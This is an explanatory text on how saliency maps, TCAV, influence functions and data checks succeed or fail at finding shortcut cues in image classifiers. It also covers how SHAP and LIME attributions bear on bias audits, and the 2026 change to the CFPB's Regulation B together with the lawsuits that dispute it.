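An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the metal letter on an X-ray can cover the letter and check whether the age estimates change. Without a suspected cue to test, the engineer would need a saliency map to draw attention to one that nobody was looking for. Researchers often cite three successes as evidence that maps can do this, but the three cases differ in how much the researchers involved already knew.

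### Huskies in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin knew about the shortcut because they had planted it. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier trained on them labelled 60 other photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

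Twenty-seven graduate students with some training in machine learning looked at ten predictions from a classifier that labelled images as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

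| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so the cue was unnamed for them, and the explanations clearly helped them find it. But almost half had already guessed it from ten pictures, including two that the model had misclassified in ways that pointed directly to the snow. The experiment also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without seeing explanations.

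In another experiment from the same paper, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on cues such as email headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of these cues was 88.6% accurate on the test posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw short explanations from both classifiers side by side, and most picked the one that worked better on the web pages. This is good evidence that people can notice a cue without being warned about it. However, the workers had a better classifier to compare with, and most people can see that an author's name has nothing to do with religion.

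### The tag on the horse pictures

The second success involved a cue that nobody had planted. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP maps to examine how much two classifiers relied on an object's surroundings in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes. One classifier was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. For a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag.

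The researchers were already examining the parts of the image outside the horse, but they had no reason to suspect a tag. The problem wasn't apparent from accuracy either, since the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% on horses and the neural network, which relied on the horse itself, had 81.60%.

Four years later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Erasing it stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car changed the classification from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence of the shortcut than the map, which only indicated where to make them.

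### Sorting the maps into groups

Reading maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

1. Draw an LRP map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the attributions in each cell.
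3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. For $n$ maps, the number of these neighbours is about $\log n$.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to estimate how many groups there are.
5. Look at the pictures and maps in each group and work out what they have in common.

For step 4, let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that contains each map's number of links. The matrix

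$$L = D - W$$

has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the others. If four maps form two separate pairs, for example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. In real data, groups usually have a few links between them. Adding a faint link of weight 0.1 between the two pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Two are still close to zero and a large jump follows, so the analyst would look for two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale $L$ so that they can compare classes of different sizes.

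For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide pictures. Clustering the photographs gave only one connected group, so clustering the maps revealed differences that clustering the photographs did not.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result only confirmed that clustering would have found it. Clustering also revealed a shortcut they didn't know about, in the aeroplane class. One group of maps was bright along the top and bottom edges, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square pictures, so a program had filled the gaps at the edges by copying the outermost pixels, which usually gave aeroplane pictures a plain blue border.

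They checked this by making the pictures square in five other ways. Each lowered the average aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes, and a border of random noise lowered it most. On pictures without aeroplanes, a border of a suitable plain colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

Clustering is likely to miss a cue that appears in a different place in each picture, because saliency maps compared on a fixed grid would not look alike. It may also miss a cue that appears in every picture of a class, since the maps would form a single group. A person still has to recognise what the pictures in a group share.

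### COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a shortcut before they drew any saliency maps. Several published models had learned to detect COVID-19 from positive and negative chest X-rays that came from different places. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive ones that other researchers had collected from publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would perfectly separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones. An earlier study had found that networks could detect pneumonia from differences in the text printed on X-rays. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

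They then used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the letters that mark left and right.

To test the letters, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive picture and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as

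$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of random patches and $r$ is how many of them had a larger effect than the letters. The published values imply that no random patch lowered the positive picture's score as much, and that only four raised the negative picture's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57.

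The researchers used the maps to narrow a general suspicion about the data to particular cues they could test. The swaps involved individual pictures, so they show that the networks could use these cues but not how often the networks used them.

### Planted cues and an analyst who does not know about them

We cannot tell from success stories how many shortcuts the maps missed. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues and measured what an analyst would see if they knew about the cues and if they did not. Their 2020 test with planted backgrounds covered only the case where the analyst knows where to look.

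The networks learned to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or to recognise ten dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. It appeared in the training images of only one class, which in the hand X-ray task was children before puberty.

A planted cue does not guarantee that a network uses it, so they defined a spurious score. It is the probability that adding the cue $c$ to a picture moves the prediction to the class $j$ that had the cue in training:

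$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class of a picture without the cue, and $x_{+c}$ is the same picture with the cue added. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older and younger children moved 180 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score would be 0.90 and the network would count as faulty.

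Their measures compare pairs of maps using SSIM.

| Measure | First map | Second map or mask | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (K-SSD) | Faulty model, picture with the cue | Mask that marks only the cue | The map shows the cue |
| Unknown cue (CCM) | Faulty model, picture without the cue | Sound model, picture without the cue | The map gives no warning of the fault |
| False alarm (FAM) | Sound model, picture with the cue | Faulty model, picture with the cue | The analyst may suspect the sound model too |
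| False alarm against the mask (FAM-GT) | Sound model, picture with the cue | Mask that marks only the cue | The map shows a cue that the model does not use |

A good method would score high on the first measure and low on the other three. The average scores for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
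| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

### Why Guided Backpropagation comes first and last

Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when an analyst randomizes a network's later layers. The method was the best at showing the known tag but the worst on the other three measures. All four results follow if its maps mostly reproduce the edges in the image, as Nie and colleagues' theory predicts.

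An edge detector is the extreme case because its output does not depend on the model. It would score exactly 1 for both unknown cues and false alarms. Its score for the known cue would equal its false-alarm score against the mask, because both compare the same outline with the same mask. That score could still be high, since printed letters have sharp edges. Guided Backpropagation lies between an edge detector and a method that depends fully on the model. Its clean, dark backgrounds probably also raise its score against the mask, which is dark everywhere except at the tag.

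Subtracting the last row of the table from the first therefore gives a fairer comparison, because it measures how much more a map resembles the mask when the model uses the tag. The difference is 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation, so Guided Backpropagation no longer leads integrated gradients.

On the dog pictures, the differences nearly disappear for every method, at −0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 in the same order. The first is negative, so the gradient's maps resembled the mask slightly more when the model did *not* use the tag. An engineer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would have learned very little about the model.

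The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues regard an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the gradient's maps of ordinary X-rays did differ between faulty and sound models. But maps can also differ considerably between two sound networks, and the published tables do not include that comparison, so a score of 0.37 could reflect either the fault or the usual variation between networks. An analyst who has only the faulty model also has no sound model to compare it with.

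### A blurred background

All the methods did much worse with blur. On hand X-rays, the scores for the known cue were 0.21 for the gradient, 0.20 for SmoothGrad, 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation. The highest score on any of the three datasets was 0.35.

This is probably because blur removes detail instead of adding it. A map can outline a tag, but a blurred background has few edges, and the cue is the lack of sharpness over a wide area. Even if the map highlighted the whole background, the analyst might conclude that the model used something in it rather than the blur itself.

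The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-ray model that relies on blur. The paper does not define the measure in that table, though the measure's name suggests the same comparison with the mask.

### Asking about a concept instead of a pixel

A heat map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction is, but the analyst has to work out what that evidence is. To use an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), pixel attributions do not directly show whether "glass" or "paper" mattered more to a prediction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which addresses questions of this kind.

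The analyst collects pictures that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that do not. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations $h$ in one of its layers. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector $v_c$ that points towards the concept. For a picture $x$ and a class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla_h f_k(h(x)) \cdot v_c,$$

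which measures whether the score for the class rises as the activations move towards the concept. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), for example, it is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive.

With TCAV, the analyst can choose concepts after training but has to think of them first. Adebayo and colleagues tested the planted cues as concepts, along with six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones when the concepts included the tag or the stripes, but not when they included blur. Using only the six medical concepts, the researchers found no significant difference between faulty and sound models for any of the cues, so an analyst who had not thought to test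 for a tag would have seen nothing unusual. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency methods, however.

ACE is a method for proposing concepts automatically. It cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions had a similar limitation. For a test picture with the cue, a faulty model's most influential training examples included more pictures with the same cue. But the analyst has to choose such a test picture and then notice what the examples share. An analyst who doesn't know the cue can even be reassured by the ranking, because the faulty models did better on a common quality score, the share of top examples that belong to the test picture's own class.

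### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that recognise dog breeds. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or predictions alone, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

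| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident in the model without rejecting it. Influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, which suggests that they raised general doubt more than they helped participants detect the fault.

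Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected the faulty model. A score for a named concept may be easier to act on than a bright patch that needs interpreting. The warning alone was not enough, since informed participants without explanations gave the faulty model a median of 4 and the sound one 3.

This study is better evidence about a model in use than the husky experiment, because it had a control group and included a sound model. SmoothGrad did better than the headline result suggests, since people with SmoothGrad maps in both groups rated the sound model one point higher than the faulty one. That difference might help in deciding which of several models to investigate further, but not in deciding whether one model is safe to release.

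### Can a program see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be present in the explanations even if people do not notice it. They also objected that the SSIM measures barely distinguished an ideal explanation method from random noise in a simulated test. The ideal method scored 1.000 for the known cue, 0.991 for the unknown cue and 0.990 for false alarms, while noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996.

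Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then trained a classifier to distinguish explanations of 70 faulty models from explanations of 70 sound ones, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 equals guessing. On the simulated methods, the ideal heat map scored 0.823 and noise scored 0.512.

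The score also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance $d$ between the maps of faulty and sound models. No reader can be right more often than $(1 + d)/2$, so an accuracy of 0.80 on unseen models means $d$ is at least about 0.60.

The experiments covered integrated gradients, a method that finds influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations. One dataset had flat shapes and the other had computer-generated scenes of solid objects. The planted cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture.

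| Pictures and cue | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Concept extraction | Integrated gradients, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 | 0.590 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 | 0.689 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.610 |
| Solid objects, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 | 1.00 |
| Solid objects, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 | 0.997 |
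| Solid objects, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 | 0.984 |

The most surprising results are in the last column, where the pictures did not contain the cue or belong to the class it had marked in training. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps of the solid objects that revealed the fault, yet the classifier was almost always right.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether maps look alike and whether people notice a fault, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a classifier trained on labelled maps from 140 models could find any difference. People looking at the pictures did not know the fault, but the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same fault. An engineer who could build those 70 models would already know the cue and could test for it by adding it to a picture.

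A more realistic test would train the classifier on models that rely on a square and then try it on models that rely on a stripe. If it still worked, engineers could train one detector on many planted cues and use it to screen for new ones. Results on simple generated shapes would also have to carry over to photographs and X-rays, where models without a shortcut may differ more from one another.

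### Looking for shortcuts in the data

A model can learn a shortcut only if the training data contain one, so an engineer can also search the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective separates the positive from the negative cases in a dataset with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, its cue is a possible shortcut.

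The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is closely related to the blur that the saliency methods failed to detect in 2022, so this approach addresses one of their main weaknesses. Someone still has to name each cue and build a detective for it, and a clean result applies only to the cues that the detectives cover.

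A more recent tool, AutoQC, runs statistical and AI-based checks on large collections of chest X-rays before anyone trains a model. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the tool gives developers an overview of their data and suggests which images to review by hand. A reviewer may notice an unexpected cue in these images. But neither approach can establish that a trained model uses a cue, because a shortcut can be present in the data without the model using it.

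### A procedure for one model and no suspect

1. List possible cues before drawing any maps. For the hand X-rays, these would include the hospital, the machine, letters and tags, the position of the hand, and how a program cropped, padded or compressed the picture. Add properties such as sharpness and contrast, because a heat map is unlikely to suggest them.

2. Check which cues predict the label in the training data. If 60% of the X-rays of older children have a metal letter and 10% of the others do, the letter goes near the top of the list.

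3. Add each cue to pictures without it and, where possible, remove it from pictures that have it. Measure the change in the model's output, and make the same change with random patches of the same size as a control. If adding the letter raises the age estimate by nine months on average and random patches raise it by half a month, the model uses the letter. For a classifier, calculate the spurious score. If none of 200 predictions moves to the suspected class, the true score is probably below 1.5%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

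4. Use maps to add to the list. Cluster the maps for each class or age group, and look for groups with high attributions outside the areas that a specialist would examine. Give each suspicious feature a name and return to step 3. Keep a cue on the list even if no map highlights it.

5. Allow for the number of tests. With 50 harmless cues and a 5% threshold, two or three would appear to matter by chance. A threshold of 0.001 keeps the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%. With DeGrave and colleagues' formula, reaching that threshold takes at least 999 random patches per cue.

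6. Try the model on data from places that contributed nothing to its training. A large drop in accuracy that none of the tested cues explains means that the list may be incomplete. A small drop is less reassuring than it seems, because some shortcuts work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in pictures from other hospitals. A COVID-19 model that relied on either could pass this test for the wrong reason.

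## Checking for bias against groups of people

Besides marks on a picture, such as the hospital's tag in the last section, a model can rely on a person's sex or race, or on something correlated with them, and its mistakes may then affect one group more than another. An auditor checking a model for bias may want to know whether it uses a protected characteristic (an attribute, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination), whether it uses a proxy (a permitted feature that carries information about such a characteristic), or whether its decisions or errors differ between groups.

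| Question | What the answer depends on | What saliency explanations can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a protected characteristic? | The model | An attribution to the characteristic, if it is one of the inputs |
| Does the model use a proxy? | The model, and how its features relate to group membership in the population | The features the model relies on, but not whether they carry information about the group |
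| Do decisions or errors differ between groups? | The model, the decision threshold and the population, plus the true outcomes if the question is about errors | Nothing from one person's map. With data on many people, clues to the features responsible |

If the characteristic is a column in a table, the auditor can change its value for every applicant, run the model again and check whether any output changes. This test is more reliable than reading attributions. Suppose a lender codes men as 0 and women as 1, and the model lowers women's scores. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives every man an attribution of zero for sex, so an auditor who looked only at men's attributions would miss the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that SHAP can also miss a feature.

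A model that doesn't use a characteristic can still make larger errors for some groups. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so a girl's hand looks older on an X-ray than the hand of a boy her age. Suppose the difference is 12 months, half of the children are girls, and the bone-age model isn't given the child's sex and can't work it out from the image. Its best estimates will be six months too high for girls and six months too low for boys. Giving the model the child's sex would remove both errors.

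### Why zero attribution does not rule out a gap

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from area A and refuses everyone from area B. The applicant data has a column for group membership, but the model's output does not depend on it. 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in area A, so those are the groups' approval rates. The gradient, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP all give zero to a feature that does not affect the output, so the attribution to group membership is zero for every applicant.

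The attributions to area do not show the gap either. If the two groups are equally large, half of applicants get a loan, and SHAP starts from that average of 0.5. An applicant from area A gets +0.5 for area, and an applicant from area B gets −0.5. The table compares this city with another where the same model is used but each group is split evenly between the two areas.

| | First city | Second city |
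|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 in area A | 80% | 50% |
| Share of group 2 in area A | 20% | 50% |
| Attribution to group, every applicant | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution to area, applicant from A | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attribution to area, applicant from B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 20% | 50% |

The explanations are the same in both cities, but the gap in approval rates is 60 points in one and zero in the other. An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot tell which city they come from.

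A less common version of SHAP fills in the missing features with values from people who resemble the applicant. In the first city, it gives an approved member of group 1 an attribution of 0.15 for group and 0.35 for area, because knowing someone's group helps predict where they live. A reader might suspect the proxy from the 0.15, but couldn't tell whether the model uses group membership or only a feature related to it.

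Attributions become much more useful once the auditor knows each applicant's group. By completeness, every output equals the same starting value plus the sum of its SHAP values $\phi_i(x)$. Averaging over each group $g$ and subtracting removes the starting value:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid g = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid g = 2] = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x) \mid g = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x) \mid g = 2]\Big).$$

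In the first city, the average attribution to area is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ for group 1 and −0.3 for group 2. The difference of 0.6 equals the gap in approval rates, so the method attributes the entire gap to area.

The breakdown applies to whatever output the method explains. SHAP can explain the final yes-or-no decision because it only has to run the model. Gradient methods have to explain the score used to make the decision instead, because the gradient of the decision itself is zero almost everywhere. The feature that contributes most to a gap in average scores may not be the one that contributes most to a gap in approvals.

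Whether area is a proxy depends on where each group lives in the city. If the groups are of equal size, someone who guesses an applicant's group from the area will be right 80% of the time in the first city and 50% in the second. Real data usually resemble the first city. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined four datasets on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. In every dataset, a model could predict people's sex or race from the other features clearly better than chance. Deleting the protected column therefore leaves much of its information in the data.

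### Doctors and nurses

The strongest case for using saliency maps to detect bias comes from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%.

The maps showed that the network focused on people's faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. These errors arose because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per job the same, and retrained the network. It was then 90% accurate on a more balanced test set.

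This case suited Grad-CAM, whose maps do change when the model's parameters change. A face is a compact region that a coarse map can mark, unlike a blurred background, and people can recognise without medical training that hairstyle is a poor reason to classify someone as a nurse. The retraining is better evidence of bias than the maps, because the number of pictures stayed the same, so extra data cannot explain the improvement.

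Gender cannot have been the network's only cue, however. A classifier that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of the training pictures, the average of 78% and 93%, but for only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. A bright patch on a face also doesn't show which feature the network used, which could be age or a surgical cap as well as gender. Selvaraju and colleagues settled this partly by checking who was misclassified. A table of accuracy by job and gender would have exposed the problem without any maps, but the paper doesn't report one for either network. The maps added the location of the cue, which pointed to faces and hair rather than, say, differences in clothing.

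Counting suspicious maps is a poor substitute for such a table. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) again used images of doctors and nurses. They treated a Grad-CAM map as biased if it focused on the face or head, and unbiased if it focused on clothing or a stethoscope. They then compared three measures built from such maps with the actual difference in accuracy between groups. One measure greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model when the maps were imperfect. This could happen because Grad-CAM's patches are coarse and a stethoscope hangs close to the chin. If a fair model's maps highlighted part of the face in 15 pictures out of 100, a simple count would give a bias of 15% even though the accuracy gap is zero.

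The kind of explanation also affects which problems people notice. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four kinds of explanation to more than 160 crowd workers and asked them to judge whether a model was fair. The kind that best exposes unfairness throughout a model may differ from the kind that best exposes unfair treatment in particular cases. The workers' reactions also depended on what they already thought about algorithmic fairness, so a panel's judgment of explanations partly reflects its members' existing views.

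### Are the explanations equally good for every group?

An auditor who relies on explanations also has to know whether they describe the model equally well for different groups. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this with fidelity, the agreement between a model and the simpler model used to explain it. For LIME, fidelity is the share of people for whom LIME's linear model gives the same yes-or-no prediction as the model being explained. The table shows the average difference in this share between groups, in percentage points.

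| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The gaps were small for logistic regression, probably because a linear explanation suits a nearly linear model. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity was 21.4 points below the average for the racial group where it was lowest. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so the overall figure alone would not have shown this gap.

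Explanations can be worse for the larger group. In the income data, fidelity for the worse-served sex was 20.6 points below fidelity for the other sex but only 6.9 points below the average. These gaps imply that the worse-served sex makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but completeness guarantees this whether or not the individual attributions are useful. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as people often do to make explanations readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

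Can an unequal explanation hide an unequal model? Write $b(x)$ for the real model's output, $s(x)$ for the simple model's, and $\epsilon(x) = s(x) - b(x)$ for the error. Averaging over each group gives the theorem that Balagopalan and colleagues prove:

$$\text{gap}(s) - \text{gap}(b) = \bar\epsilon_1 - \bar\epsilon_2,$$

where the gap is the difference in average output between the groups and $\bar\epsilon_1$ and $\bar\epsilon_2$ are the average errors. Suppose the real model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, while the simple model approves 55% and 50%. The average errors are −5 and +10 points, so the gap shrinks by 15 points, from 20 to 5. An auditor who studied only the simple model would think the lender much fairer than it is.

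Fidelity does not measure the direction of errors, which matters here. Suppose the real model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and the simple model agrees with it for 90% of each group. If every disagreement is a refusal in group 1 and an approval in group 2, the simple model approves 50% of both, and the gap disappears even though fidelity is equal. In the income data, by contrast, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but average errors differed by only 0.8 points. LIME's linear models would therefore have reproduced the overall gap fairly accurately while describing many individual men badly. An auditor should check fidelity before relying on individual explanations, and average errors before relying on the simple model's approval rates.

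Attempts to close the fidelity gaps had mixed success. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME's linear models with extra weight on the cases those models had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points could remain. Rebalancing the groups mostly did not help when the explanation was a small decision tree. Proxies for group membership appear to be part of the cause. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from ten features that carried almost no information about sex, the fidelity gap fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, that model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so an explanation could easily agree with it.

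Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey this research in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and conclude that equal attributions across groups are necessary but not sufficient for all groups to be equally able to understand and act on explanations. For example, two applicants may both learn that a short rental history counted against them, but only one may have a landlord willing to report payments. Popoola and Sheppard also conclude that establishing how fair an explanation is requires assumptions about what causes what, as well as observed data.

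### An order of work for an audit

1. Choose the groups and the outcome, and collect enough cases. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, so there may be no gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, it runs from about 6 to 14. Combinations such as older women of one ethnic group need separate samples, and Balagopalan and colleagues left combinations out because theirs were too small.

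2. Measure decisions and errors for each group before drawing any maps. For the bone-age model, this means the average error in months for girls and boys, with its sign. For a lender, it includes the share of people refused among those who would have repaid. A lender learns who repays only by lending, so wrongly refused applicants leave no trace in its records. Approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold can fill part of that hole.

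3. Change the protected characteristic in each record, if the model receives it, and count how many decisions change.

4. Use attributions to break the gap down by feature. Suppose the lender approves 62% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, and the average SHAP values divide the 18 points into 11 for time at current address, 5 for missed payments and 2 for income. Time at address is the first feature to investigate. Check how well it predicts group membership, and whether it helps to predict repayment within each group.

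5. Change one thing, retrain the model and repeat step 2 on new applicants. Without time at address, the approval rates might be 58% and 49%. The gap is then 9 points and not the 7 that the breakdown suggested, because a related feature such as rent records has taken over part of the work. Attributions describe the model that produced them, so only a new measurement can show what the next model does.

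6. Compare accuracy before and after the change, for each group separately. A gap can close because the model has become worse for everyone. When Balagopalan and colleagues pushed the bar exam model close to equal pass rates, it predicted a pass for more than 99% of students.

### How the law bears on the three questions

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. For decades the regulation recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under that test, a practice could break the law if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The wording dates from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy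 group. Under the effects test, the 60-point gap in the first city would have been a reason to demand that the lender justify using area.

The CFPB removed the test in a rule it issued on April 22, 2026. According to the agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new position is that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

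Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the revised regulation, so it still matters whether a credit model uses a protected characteristic and whether someone chose a proxy to exclude a group. A saliency explanation can show that a model relies on an applicant's area, but finding out why the lender included area requires checking its documents and asking its staff. A difference in approval rates may still prompt that investigation, although the CFPB no longer reads the Act as prohibiting such a difference by itself.

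Two lawsuits dispute this reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. The case also involves companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Lenders have to follow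 the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

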